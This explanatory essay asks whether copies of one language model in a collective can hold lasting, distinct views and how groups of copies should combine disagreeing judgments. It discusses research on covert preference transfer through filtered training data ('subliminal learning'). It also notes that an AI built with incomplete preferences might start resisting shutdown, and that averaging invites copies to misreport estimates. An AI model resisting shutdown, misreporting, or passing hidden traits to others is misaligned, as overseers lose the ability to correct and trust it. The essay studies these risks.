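A role prompt such as "you are a sceptical reviewer" takes only a few dozen tokens. It matters for a collective only if it changes the copy's decisions and mistakes, not just its style.

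*I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights* (Jozefiak, 2026) describes a small trial that shows how easy it is to confuse the two. Each morning, ten agents running on the model Opus 5 read 30 new posts from Hacker News, Reddit and X, and estimated each post's probability of becoming popular within 48 hours. Five were clones with the same instructions. The other five had different roles and information. Three specialized in one site each, one considered only whether a topic had been popular for the past month, and one had no access to anything recent.

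On the first night, the five varied agents gave very different explanations but almost the same numbers. Jozefiak saw this as one opinion expressed in different ways. The varied agents' forecasts correlated at 0.909 on average, compared with 0.959 for the clones, and on 26 of the 30 posts all five varied agents' forecasts fell within a range of five percentage points. If their errors were as closely correlated as their forecasts, the varied agents would be equivalent to 1.08 independent votes and the clones to 1.03.

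Over the full 14 nights, the varied agents' forecasts stayed apart. Their average squared error was 0.0225, against 0.0275 for the clones. But giving every post the same probability would have worked about as well as either group, which Jozefiak blames on an invented base rate that was wrong by a factor of 15. Constant forecasts are hard to beat when success is rare. If 2% of posts become popular, forecasting 2% for all of them gives an average squared error of 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02. The trial suggests that giving copies both roles and different information can separate their forecasts, but not that this made the forecasts useful.

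*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) directly measured shared errors among copies given the roles of sceptic, advocate and domain expert. The advocate and the expert tended to make errors on the same questions, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.93 across the four sets of questions. The sceptic's errors were less correlated with the advocate's on two harder sets (0.29 and 0.38), but remained strongly correlated on the other two. The average correlation across all the questions and all three pairs of roles was 0.67. Begin and colleagues found about the same correlation between copies with no roles, although on different questions.

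Giving copies different strategies doesn't necessarily work better than giving them different personas. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes a mathematics competition entry that told each copy to use its own strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, so that the copies would make different mistakes. The paper concludes that this idea is wrong and that the underlying model's accuracy matters much more.

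Even when a role changes a copy's answers, the change may have little to do with the role. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that switching between personas, even closely related ones, changes which multiple-choice questions a model gets right. If roles worked by giving a copy an outlook, similar roles should lead to similar mistakes. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that expert roles usually helped or made no difference, while irrelevant details such as a name or a colour often lowered accuracy, even in the largest models. Both results seem to reflect sensitivity to wording more than a point of view.

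### Choosing answers that already differ

A developer can sample many answers and keep the ones that disagree, instead of asking copies to be different. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* tested this by having a model write ten answers and starting the debate from five of them, chosen to include as many distinct conclusions as possible. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average number of distinct answers in a group of five rose from 1.92 to 2.32, and the chance that at least one of the five was right rose from 74% to 90%.

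The final decisions improved much less. Having the right answer among the starting answers doesn't help much if the copies can't recognize it. Debates that started from the selected answers beat a simple majority vote in 11 of 16 comparisons across two models and eight sets of questions. Without the selection step, the variety of the first answers barely predicted whether debate would help, with correlations of 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

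The same work therefore trained the copies to state their confidence and to use each other's. If w is a copy's stated confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the training rewards the copy in proportion to log w when it is right and log(1 − w) when it is wrong. For example, a copy that states 0.9 loses 0.11 if right and 2.30 if wrong. Under this rule, a copy does best on average by stating its real chance of being right. With both changes, debating copies of Qwen solved 93.2% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 90.8% for a majority vote and 84.7% for ordinary debate.

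This improves how copies settle their differences, but it doesn't give any of them a viewpoint, because the software could make any copy the dissenter by assigning it the minority answer.

### Documents and private memories

Different documents are a better basis for a viewpoint than different roles, because they give a copy reasons that the other copies haven't considered. A private memory carries this difference from one task to the next. After each task, the copy writes notes to a file that only it can read, and the software adds the file to its context before the next task.

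Memories can produce lasting differences even between copies that start out identical and do the same work. Suppose each copy's memory file begins with one note favouring option A and one favouring option B. In every session, the copy picks A with a probability equal to A's share of the notes, then adds a note recording its choice. A copy that picks A first then has two notes out of three for A, so it picks A next time with probability 2/3.

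Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. Each new note changes the share less than the one before, so the share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Two copies with private files end up with leanings that differ by 1/3 on average. If they write to one shared file, their leanings never differ. Choi and colleagues used essentially the same counting rule in their model of debate, where the copies stay alike because they all count the same answers.

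Leanings that arise this way would pass a test of stability, because a developer who asks again from the same notes file will find the same leaning. But by Hanson's argument about priors, a copy that knows its notes grew out of random draws has no reason to trust them more than another copy's notes. This argument doesn't apply to notes from different tasks, because they contain evidence.

Real models don't follow the counting rule exactly, but their own earlier text strongly influences them. In Qian's mixed committees, criticism from another member barely changed the probability a model assigned to the option it had already chosen. For Qwen3.8-27B, that probability rose by three percentage points on average. The criticism still had some effect, because in 46 of 55 cases Qwen went from completely agreeing with its earlier reasoning to mostly agreeing with it. These exchanges lasted only a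 few turns, so they can't show whether a memory would keep a copy's opinion stable for months.

Private memories take up space in the context, and a mistake in the notes can affect every later task. They also conflict with the usual reason for running a collective. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that groups of copies perform better when they share important context and what they have learned. But each note they share also makes the copies more alike.

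### Adapters

A developer can also change the weights without training a whole new network. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula. If W₀ is one of the network's grids of weights, the adapted copy uses

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

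where B is a tall, narrow grid, A is a short, wide one, r is their shared narrow dimension (the rank), and α controls the size of the change. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, W₀ contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, A and B together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

Specialized copies need little extra memory because a server can hold one set of original weights and attach a different adapter for each copy, perhaps one trained on medical records and another on legal cases. Unlike a role prompt, an adapter takes up no space in the context, so other copies' messages can't push it out. But errors in the original model that the extra training didn't cover are likely to remain in every copy.

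### One network with an identity number

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and the training software adjusts the program's weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Researchers who train a team of agents this way often use one network for all of them and give each agent its own identity number as an extra input. Sharing a network lets each agent benefit from what the others learn. Like the identifiers in leader election, the number allows identical programs to behave differently but doesn't force them to.

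In practice such agents tend towards one policy, or rule for choosing actions. In a simplified version of the network, an agent's score for an action is the sum of a part that depends on what the agent observes and a part that depends on its number. With ten agents, experience from all ten adjusts the first part, but only an agent's own experience adjusts the part for its number. If an action works well early on, training makes all ten agents more likely to choose it. For example, two robots that could leave a room by separate doors may both learn to use the nearer one and block each other.

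Diversity objectives counter this by paying agents to be distinguishable. They build on a method for making a single agent learn varied behaviour. In *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018), Eysenbach and colleagues gave one agent a random skill number, i, at the start of each attempt, and trained a second network to guess that number from the situation, s, that the agent had reached. The agent's bonus was

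log q(i | s) − log p(i)

where q is the probability that the second network gives to the correct number and p is the probability of getting it by chance. With four equally common numbers, p is 1/4. If the agent behaves the same way whatever its number, the best possible q is also 1/4 and the bonus is zero. If its behaviour always gives the number away, q is 1 and the bonus is log 4, or about 1.39. *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Chenghao Li and colleagues, applied a similar bonus to whole teams, with each agent's identity number in place of the skill number. It also gave each agent a small part of the network to itself, with a penalty that kept the agents similar unless a difference was useful.

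The drawback is that such a bonus rewards any visible difference, useful or not. Language models could earn it with five accents.

Epoch AI expects developers to stop writing roles by hand and start training copies to work together, so the tendency of copies to converge on one policy may become important for language models too. Adding an identity number to a prompt seems to do little. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) labelled copies of Llama-3 with names such as GEN1 and CRIT2 and gave each a short description of its job. The labelled copies solved 50.8% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 51.6% for ordinary debate.

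### Training copies separately

Subramaniam and colleagues wanted to improve a model by training it on its own answers, which usually stops working after a few rounds because the answers become too similar. They therefore trained copies of one model, each on different data. Three copies became generators, which write first answers, and three became critics, which revise them.

Each round of training has four steps:

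1. The generators answer 500 problems, and the critics then read the answers and write new ones.
2. A majority vote among the final answers decides which answer to treat as correct, so nobody has to supply the real solutions.
3. Each generator trains on its own first answers, but only those that match the vote.
4. Each critic trains on its own records of debates that ended with the chosen answer, including cases where it began with a different one.

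The system built on the model Phi-3 solved 58.8% of the competition problems after one round and 66.0% after five, while the one built on Mistral went from 22.5% to 28.2%. When Subramaniam and colleagues instead trained a single model on the answers that won the vote, accuracy peaked after one round and then fell.

The measures of variety included how dissimilar the responses were in meaning and how low a probability one critic assigned to the other critics' responses. With separate training, dissimilarity in meaning stayed level over the five rounds, while the responses became less probable to other critics. With a single model, variety dropped sharply. Running that model at a higher temperature didn't close the accuracy gap between it and the separately trained models.

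A simple model from the same work shows how identical copies can grow apart. Suppose a copy's skill is divided among three topics, and each round of training multiplies its skill in a topic by 1 plus that topic's share of the total. If one topic happens to get a 36% share and the others 32% each, its share grows to 42% after five rounds and 62% after ten. Another copy may by chance get a small lead in a different topic, so the two specialize differently.

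However, the actual procedure limits this process because a generator trains only on answers that match the majority vote. If only one copy has learned to solve some type of problem and it can't persuade the others, the procedure discards its correct answers. The method therefore preserves different ways of reaching an answer better than it preserves minority answers. The share of models that differed from the majority stayed roughly constant over the rounds, but this doesn't show whether the same model kept dissenting for the same reasons.

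Separate training also accounts for only part of the improvement. After one round of training, a debate among copies of a single retrained model scored 2 to 5 percentage points lower on the competition problems than a debate among separately trained ones, but with only 500 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Separate training had a clearer advantage in later rounds, when it kept working. But the developer has to train, store and run six networks. Subramaniam and colleagues needed four high-end graphics processors for models that were small even then, and suggest that sharing some weights might reduce the computing resources required.

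### What pulls retrained copies back together

Separately trained copies stay different only if later training keeps them apart, and several common practices make them more alike, such as retraining all the copies on their pooled output. Suppose a model answers A 70% of the time and B otherwise. Three copies vote, and the developer retrains the model until it gives each answer as often as the vote chose it. If each copy picks A with probability p, the majority picks A with probability 3p² − 2p³, so the first round raises A's share from 70% to 78%. Three more rounds raise it to 88%, 96% and then 99.5%, whether or not A is right.

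Averaging the copies' weights removes their differences faster. If two copies have changed by D₁ and D₂ from the same weights W₀, their average is W₀ + (D₁ + D₂)/2. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, and the copies become identical again when both load the averaged weights. Developers have a good reason to do this, because *Model Soups* (2022), by Wortsman and colleagues, showed that averaging several retrained versions of a model can produce one that is more accurate than any of them.

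Training can also pass a preference from one copy to another through text that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a properly formatted list and trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's more often than it had before the training.

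The proposed explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change D. The teacher's outputs on the number task then differ from the student's by about JD, where J describes how strongly each output responds to each weight. One small training step of size η toward the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJD. The dot product of that change and D is η|JD|², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any task therefore tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's, and D may include the change that made the teacher fond of an animal.

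van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect and found that it varies enormously. In one case, students based on Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78% of their responses, compared with 0.06% for students whose teacher had no such preference. Some students instead became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal, and the model Ministral showed almost no effect.

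Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a fragile by-product of adapters. It was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf 50% of the time when the test used the same opening instructions as its training, but 13% of the time when the instructions were empty. An untrained copy of Qwen named it 9% of the time.

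Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree with part of this. They produced the effect without adapters, by retraining all the weights of a small model called Pythia. They also found it between models with different starting weights, though it was much weaker. They counted a student as affected if its preference exceeded that of every student in a control group. When teacher and student were the same version of Pythia, 97% of training runs met this standard, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had read their training text in a different order, 19% met it, with a typical increase of 0.8 points.

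That advantage for matching models disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of from finished lists of numbers. Most of these experiments used very small models and simple preferences, so they don't show how far a moral or political outlook would spread through a collective. But they do show that filtering out explicit opinions may not be enough to keep copies' viewpoints distinct when they train on each other's work. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, each model trained on its own responses, which limits this kind of influence, although the critics had received summaries of the others' answers.

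### Several voices in one process

A developer who wants several perspectives on a problem may need only one copy. Reasoning models write a long text before they answer, and *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that this text often resembles a conversation among people with different personalities and expertise.

Researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and several ordinary models, then used another model to count conversational features in the resulting texts. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's texts were 35 percentage points more likely than those of its ordinary counterpart to contain a question followed by its answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift in perspective. In one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five voices, including a sceptical one that rechecked assumptions.

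To test whether this style helps, Kim and colleagues strengthened an internal signal linked to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", in a smaller reasoning model. Its accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and its reasoning contained more self-questioning. In another experiment, questions and objections began to appear in the reasoning of a small model rewarded only for correct answers and proper formatting. Models first trained on written dialogues also learned faster than models first trained on monologues with the same correct answers, reaching 38% accuracy at an early stage, compared with 28%.

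This is good evidence that a back-and-forth style helps models reason, but weaker evidence that one text contains several points of view. The judging model was asked to find different voices. Its counts of the speakers in transcripts of human debates had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers, but those transcripts really did have several speakers. A sentence such as "Wait, that can't be right" may be one process correcting itself. The voices also share a context, so none can form a first opinion without access to what the others have written.

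These experiments didn't test whether separate copies add anything when given the same amount of computation. Epoch AI reports that a Claude research system with several agents scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on one of Anthropic's internal tests, but it used 3.75 times as many tokens. Several of the fairer comparisons that Qian reviews found that debate doesn't reliably beat one well-prompted model or repeated sampling. In another, by Wunderlich and colleagues (2026), interaction between models worked better at some budgets and voting among independent answers worked better at others.

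Separate copies have a clearer advantage when they can read different documents, when one context can't hold all the material, or when speed matters. For a short question like the one about streaming, where every copy has the same information, one process that argues with itself may produce most of the useful objections. But it won't produce a lasting dissenter, because the opposing views don't continue after the text ends.

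### When does a retrained copy stop being a copy?

Changing a single weight technically makes a different program, but that definition is too strict to be useful because a tiny change to every weight might never alter an answer. Counting the changed weights doesn't help either, because an adapter adds few numbers but changes the calculation throughout the network. The adapter that made Qwen favour wolves had a large effect under one set of instructions and hardly any under another, so whether that adapted model behaves like a copy of the original depends on what is in its context.

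A more practical test is to give both models the same contexts and compare the probabilities they assign to answers. If the probabilities match on every question the collective has to decide, the models are still copies for that purpose, and counting them as two voters would be a mistake. If the probabilities consistently differ, the models don't have a common prior, so Aumann's theorem no longer requires them to agree.

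Their shared origin can still matter after their answers diverge. Tang and colleagues also tested versions of Pythia that had the same starting weights but were trained on the same text in a different order. Among the affected students, the typical increase was 6 percentage points, compared with 35 points for identical models and 0.8 points for models that shared neither starting weights nor training order. Two retrained copies may disagree on most questions and still be similar enough for one to pick up the other's preferences from a list of numbers.

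## How can the collective decide as one while its members disagree?

Copies with different memories, instructions or weights may never agree, but a collective often has to choose a single action, such as releasing a software update or holding it back. A vote can choose the action without resolving the disagreement, because each copy's answer and reasons stay in its context whatever the result. The dissenters' influence depends on the rule for combining the copies' answers.

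Most groups of interacting language models use a majority vote, a judge or consensus to decide, according to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025). The software in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) lets a developer define consensus as agreement from 50%, 66% or all of the members.

### One set of opinions, four rules

Suppose three copies put the probability that an update will work at 70%, 60% and 10%. The collective should release the update if it is more likely than not to work, and the update stays unreleased unless the collective approves it.

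| Rule | Calculation | Decision | Influence of the third copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Two votes to one | Release | None |
| Unanimity | One member refuses | Hold back | A veto |
| Averaging | (70 + 60 + 10)/3 = 46.7% | Hold back | Depends on how low its estimate is |
| Appointed judge | The judge's own estimate | Depends on the judge | Total if it is the judge, otherwise only what its arguments earn |

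If the third copy had said 49%, the majority vote would be the same, but the average would be about 60% and the collective would release the update. Averaging therefore reflects how strongly a minority holds its view, and also gives members a reason to exaggerate. If the third copy thought the probability was 25%, an honest report would bring the average to 51.7%, but the copy could stop the release by reporting 10% instead.

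A unanimity rule protects a minority only if the minority prefers what happens by default. If only one copy wanted to release the update, either of the others could block it.

A judge can weigh arguments instead of counting votes, but the judge is often another copy. In *Decision Protocols*, for example, the judge runs on the same model as the members, with a different persona. Such a judge is likely to share the members' misconceptions.

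*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes a rule for cases where many members share one mistake. The software merges equivalent reasoning steps, finds the points where the members' reasoning diverges, and checks the evidence there. If nine copies make the same faulty assumption and a tenth does not, the software compares the two assumptions instead of counting the copies behind each. This suits copies of one model, because their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The method works only if the software can recognize the better step.

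### When majority votes contradict each other

A collective may have to answer several related questions, and majority votes on them can conflict even if every member is consistent. Let P be "streaming would raise average results" and Q be "a rise would be worth a wider gap between pupils". Three copies agree that the school should stream if both are true and not otherwise.

| | P | Q | P and Q |
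|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Copy 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

No copy contradicts itself, but most copies accept each premise, and most reject the conclusion that follows from the two together. Legal scholars first noticed this problem, called the discursive dilemma, in courts. Most judges may find that there was a valid contract, and most may find that the defendant's conduct would breach it, while only a minority finds the defendant liable.

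A majority can even support each premise of a conclusion that every member rejects. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They should make this sacrifice if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so every premise has a 2–1 majority, yet all three oppose the sacrifice.

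The questions can come up at different times. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to vote on cutting other spending, and its earlier decisions limit how it can vote without contradicting itself. A collective of copies that keeps a record of its decisions has the same problem.

Averaging avoids the contradiction in the table. If yes counts as 100% and no as 0%, the averages are 67% for P, 67% for Q and 33% for both being true. A single consistent forecaster could hold those probabilities. The contradiction returns only if someone converts each average into a yes or a no.

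But averages can break other constraints. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) describes a panel of experts who estimate several economic quantities, including output per worker. The experts accept an equation connecting these quantities, but neither the panel's averages nor its medians satisfy it. For example, suppose one copy expects 2 servers to handle 100 requests each, or 200 in total, and another expects 4 servers to handle 300 each, or 1,200 in total. Their average estimates are 3 servers, 200 requests per server and 700 requests in total, but 3 × 200 is 600.

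### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the discursive dilemma is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more members that judges at least P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". It concerns rules that meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of judgments the members might hold, as long as each member is rational.
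- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No such rule can guarantee that the group's judgments are rational. Rational here means complete (the group accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts).

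The proof for three members uses the votes in the table. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that the group's judgment on a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it. P, Q and the negation of "P and Q" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it accepts P and Q while denying that both are true. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q" even though it has rejected P. The proof for two members uses only the votes of copies 1 and 2. "P and Q" and its negation have one supporter each, so the group must accept both or neither.

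Majority voting causes problems only when the questions are connected. For a single choice between two options, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of attractive conditions, as List and Pettit explain in a companion paper.

### Ways out of the dilemma

A group can escape the theorem by giving up one of its conditions. The most common way is to vote only on the premises and deduce the rest, which gives up systematicity. The three copies would then accept P and Q, so the school would stream. If they voted only on the conclusion, it would not. The copies' views are the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the procedure also decides the outcome. It is also not always obvious which propositions are the premises. One copy may reject streaming because it doubts Q, while another may be so sure streaming is wrong that it concludes P or Q must be false.

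The group can give up anonymity by appointing one member whose judgments become the group's, perhaps only when the votes conflict. Its judgments are then consistent, but it loses whatever the other members know.

Alternatively, the group can accept a proposition only if a large majority supports it, and otherwise take no position. For k questions, List and Pettit set the threshold at more than (k − 1)/k of the members. Fewer than 1/k of the members then oppose each accepted proposition, so even with k propositions, at least one member accepts them all. Since that member's views are consistent, so are the group's. With three questions, a hundred copies would need 67 votes, but three copies would have to be unanimous, so in the streaming case they would accept nothing. List and Pettit warn that most groups that could decide only this way would get very little done.

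Finally, the members' views may happen to fit a pattern that rules out the dilemma. Suppose we can line up an odd number of copies so that, on every question, those that say yes are all on one side and those that say no are all on the other. The middle copy is then always in the majority, so the majority's judgments are as consistent as that copy's. Discussion may produce this pattern, and certainly does if it makes the copies unanimous. But a developer who relies on discussion to make the majority's judgments consistent does so by removing the copies' disagreement.

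### Committees that act only by consent

Majority voting has another problem when a collective makes a series of choices. Suppose copy 1 ranks three plans A, B, C, copy 2 ranks them B, C, A, and copy 3 ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the collective starts with plan B and pays £1 for each swap that a majority supports, it can move from B to A, from A to C and from C back to B, losing £3. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate* mentions a more general result, Kenneth Arrow's theorem that every method of combining rankings fails at least one of a set of reasonable conditions.

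A committee that swaps only by unanimous consent can't lose money this way. Every member has to prefer each swap even after counting its cost, so the committee can never end up back where it started but with less money. The AI researcher John Wentworth used such committees to challenge a common argument that any system that doesn't waste resources must act as if it were maximizing a single utility function, which gives every outcome a score.

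Wentworth and a co-author later revised this view in *Why Not Subagents?*, which has an example with two people choosing a pizza. The scores below show how much each person likes three of the toppings.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David would both swap mushroom for pepperoni. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to mushroom or pepperoni. If they have anchovy or pepperoni, they keep it. Seen from outside, the two together are an agent with incomplete preferences, meaning that it does not rank some pairs of options.

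Having no preference between two options is different from liking them equally. If the pair liked anchovy and mushroom equally, and anchovy and pepperoni equally, it would also have to like mushroom and pepperoni equally. But it prefers pepperoni to mushroom, so no single set of scores can describe its choices. Wentworth originally concluded that we could view any system with incomplete preferences that nobody can exploit as a committee of this kind, in which each member has its own utility function.

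### Why the members might sign a contract

*Why Not Subagents?* argues that such a committee still misses an opportunity. John could promise not to veto swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David could promise not to veto swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Each gives something up, but together the promises let them get from mushroom to pepperoni more often, which both want.

Suppose the pair starts with mushroom or anchovy, each with probability 1/2, and then receives one offer, equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni.

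| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | John's average score | David's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| Contract | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2.5 |

The contract leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and replaces mushroom with pepperoni, so both members gain.

This balance depends on the mix of offers. If three-quarters of them were for pepperoni, David would give up anchovy too often, and his average score would fall from 2.375 to 2.25. The members can fix this by adding a lottery when they sign, so that David's promise takes effect with probability 1/3. The chance of anchovy is then 1/2 again, and both members gain 0.125.

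Once both promises are in force, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, as a single agent might. Adding John's and David's scores gives the same order, with totals of 5, 4 and 3. This fits a theorem by Harsanyi, which *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) summarizes. If the members and the group all maximize expected utility, and the group respects the members' unanimous preferences, then the group must maximize a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

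The argument has several weak points, and *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges most of them. John and David must expect the same offers, or they may not find a lottery that both like. They must look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, or they might accept mushroom in the hope of swapping it for something better. If they do plan ahead when they trade, the contract has to cover how much each topping is worth for later trades, which changes with time and new information. They must also be able to bind themselves to the contract and agree on how to divide the gains.

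Copies of one program may meet some of these conditions more easily than people do, because they start with the same expectations and a developer can enforce a contract by writing it into the software. But a contract that is good for the members may not be good for anyone else. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. Such a system might start resisting if it would gain by completing its preferences, and *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that the proposal needs a way around this argument.

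The contract doesn't make John like anchovy. It makes the pair act as one agent while its members still disagree about pizza.

### Why an outside check should come first

All the members of a panel can be wrong together, so a developer may want to add outside evidence, such as the result of running code. One way is to replace one member's vote with that evidence. Shu proves that, with an odd number of members, this can change the panel's decision only when the margin is one vote.

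Let k be the number of members and s the number who vote yes. Yes wins if s is at least (k + 1)/2. Replacing one ballot changes s by at most 1, so the result can change only if s moves from (k + 1)/2 to (k − 1)/2 or the reverse. At both values the winning side leads by one vote, and the replaced ballot must come from that side.

If m is the margin, the average change in accuracy is therefore

ΔA = P(m = 1) × [P(fix | m = 1) − P(break | m = 1)]

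where "fix" means that the new ballot turns a wrong result into a right one and "break" means the reverse. Shu's outside check ran a fifth of the available tests on each piece of code. Before any debate, 98 of the 600 votes had a margin of 1, and substituting the check's result raised accuracy on those by 5.83 percentage points. That is a gain of just under 1 point over all 600, and the sample was too small to rule out no gain at all.

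If a debate makes every panel unanimous, P(m = 1) is 0, and even a perfect check has no effect. Shu tested this on the 291 pieces of code with readable verdicts in every round, replacing each of the seven judges in turn, for 2,037 substitutions per round. Before the debate, 8 substitutions changed the result, all for the better, and they involved only two pieces of code. No substitution changed the result after any round of debate.

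The check could instead overrule the panel. Shu found that letting it overrule only close votes before the debate raised accuracy by 0.69 points, and every change was correct. After the debate, the same policy never changed a verdict. When the check could overrule any vote after the debate, whatever the margin, it was right only a third of the time, and accuracy fell by 0.34 points. Shu also cites an experiment by He and colleagues in which a language model read the whole debate and could overturn the majority. It was right in 42.7% of the cases it overturned, while a cautious classifier trained for the same job was right in 81.2%. So a unanimous panel's mistakes can still be corrected, but the votes no longer help identify them.

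It is better to collect the ballots privately, then run the check on the closest votes, and only then let the members debate. Checking only the closest votes saves effort, but in Shu's data those votes contained only about a third of the majority's errors. If a check is reliable enough on its own, the developer can use its result every time, and the margin of the vote hardly matters.

### Reporting the disagreement

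A collective can also act on one answer while reporting the others, most simply by publishing the distribution of answers. An average of 46.7% could come from estimates of 70%, 60% and 10%, or from three copies that all said about 47%. Only the first case suggests that one copy may have noticed something the others missed. But if the copies have identical contexts, the spread mostly reflects random sampling.

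A minority report adds reasons to the numbers, and it is most valuable when members have different evidence. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) studied how facts that some members hold drop out of a group's discussion. Groups reached the wrong final judgment in 19.2% of the cases that the model judged correctly when given all the facts. They also tended to end with the position that the underlying model gives when asked directly, even if members had started with different evidence and opinions. A report that a dissenter writes before the discussion would preserve facts that might otherwise be lost, but it can affect the decision only if someone reads it.

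*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses a mediator to combine the views of agents that disagree. Each agent represents a legislator and has to explain the vote that the legislator actually cast, so discussion can't change its position. The mediator collects the agents' reasons and identifies where they agree and disagree as it drafts a collective statement. This works because the votes are fixed in advance, whereas copies that were free to switch might converge before the mediator had recorded much of their disagreement.

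### A parliament of moral theories

Philosophers have designed a procedure that gives minority views influence, which reporting them does not. It is meant for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009) proposed imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability of being true, and called this a metaphor that was probably not exactly correct. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea in more detail.

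In their example, Kira is choosing her dinner. She has 40% confidence in a theory that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a rule against eating pork. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She eats the pie if she follows her most probable theory, but the linguine if she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, because the two theories that allow it have 50% of her confidence combined.

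Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, which none of the delegates would strongly object to. Most would strongly object to the pie, and a few to the clams. The delegates negotiate before they vote, believing that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even ten delegates can then shift the odds by ten percentage points, so larger groups have a reason to bargain with them.

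An actual lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost everyone rejects. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that the delegates should believe a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. This is harmless when the delegates are imaginary. A developer who ran the parliament with real copies would have to either deceive them or hold the lottery and accept some bad results.

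The parliament's choices between pairs of options can also form a loop. This happens if three theories with equal numbers of delegates rank three options as the copies ranked plans A, B and C. Considering all of a person's future decisions at once would remove the problem, but nobody could do the calculation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, add that the parliament proposal leaves so much open that it is largely unclear what a parliament would decide, and they use bargaining theory to make it more precise.

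### One agent or many?

A committee that acts consistently while its members disagree could be one agent with an inner conflict or several agents with a shared procedure. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and can act on its environment to pursue those goals in line with its representations. Companies, courts and states can meet these conditions. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by attributing aims and beliefs to it. List argues that if we can't explain a group's behaviour without doing this, we have a provisional reason to think that the group really is an agent. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment don't qualify, because calling them an agent doesn't help explain what they do.

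On this view, a group can be an agent even when its members disagree. A party can be deeply divided over its aims and still be an agent, as long as treating it as one helps explain what it does overall.

List and Pettit also defend group agency with the discursive dilemma. A group that votes on premises may adopt a conclusion that all its members reject, as in the employees' pay sacrifice example. Two groups with the same set of individual views may reach different conclusions because one votes on the premises and the other on the conclusion. List and Pettit infer that we can't reduce a group's attitudes to those of its members. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that this inference is invalid. In a collective of copies, at least, anyone who has all the ballots and the aggregation rule can calculate the group's answer.

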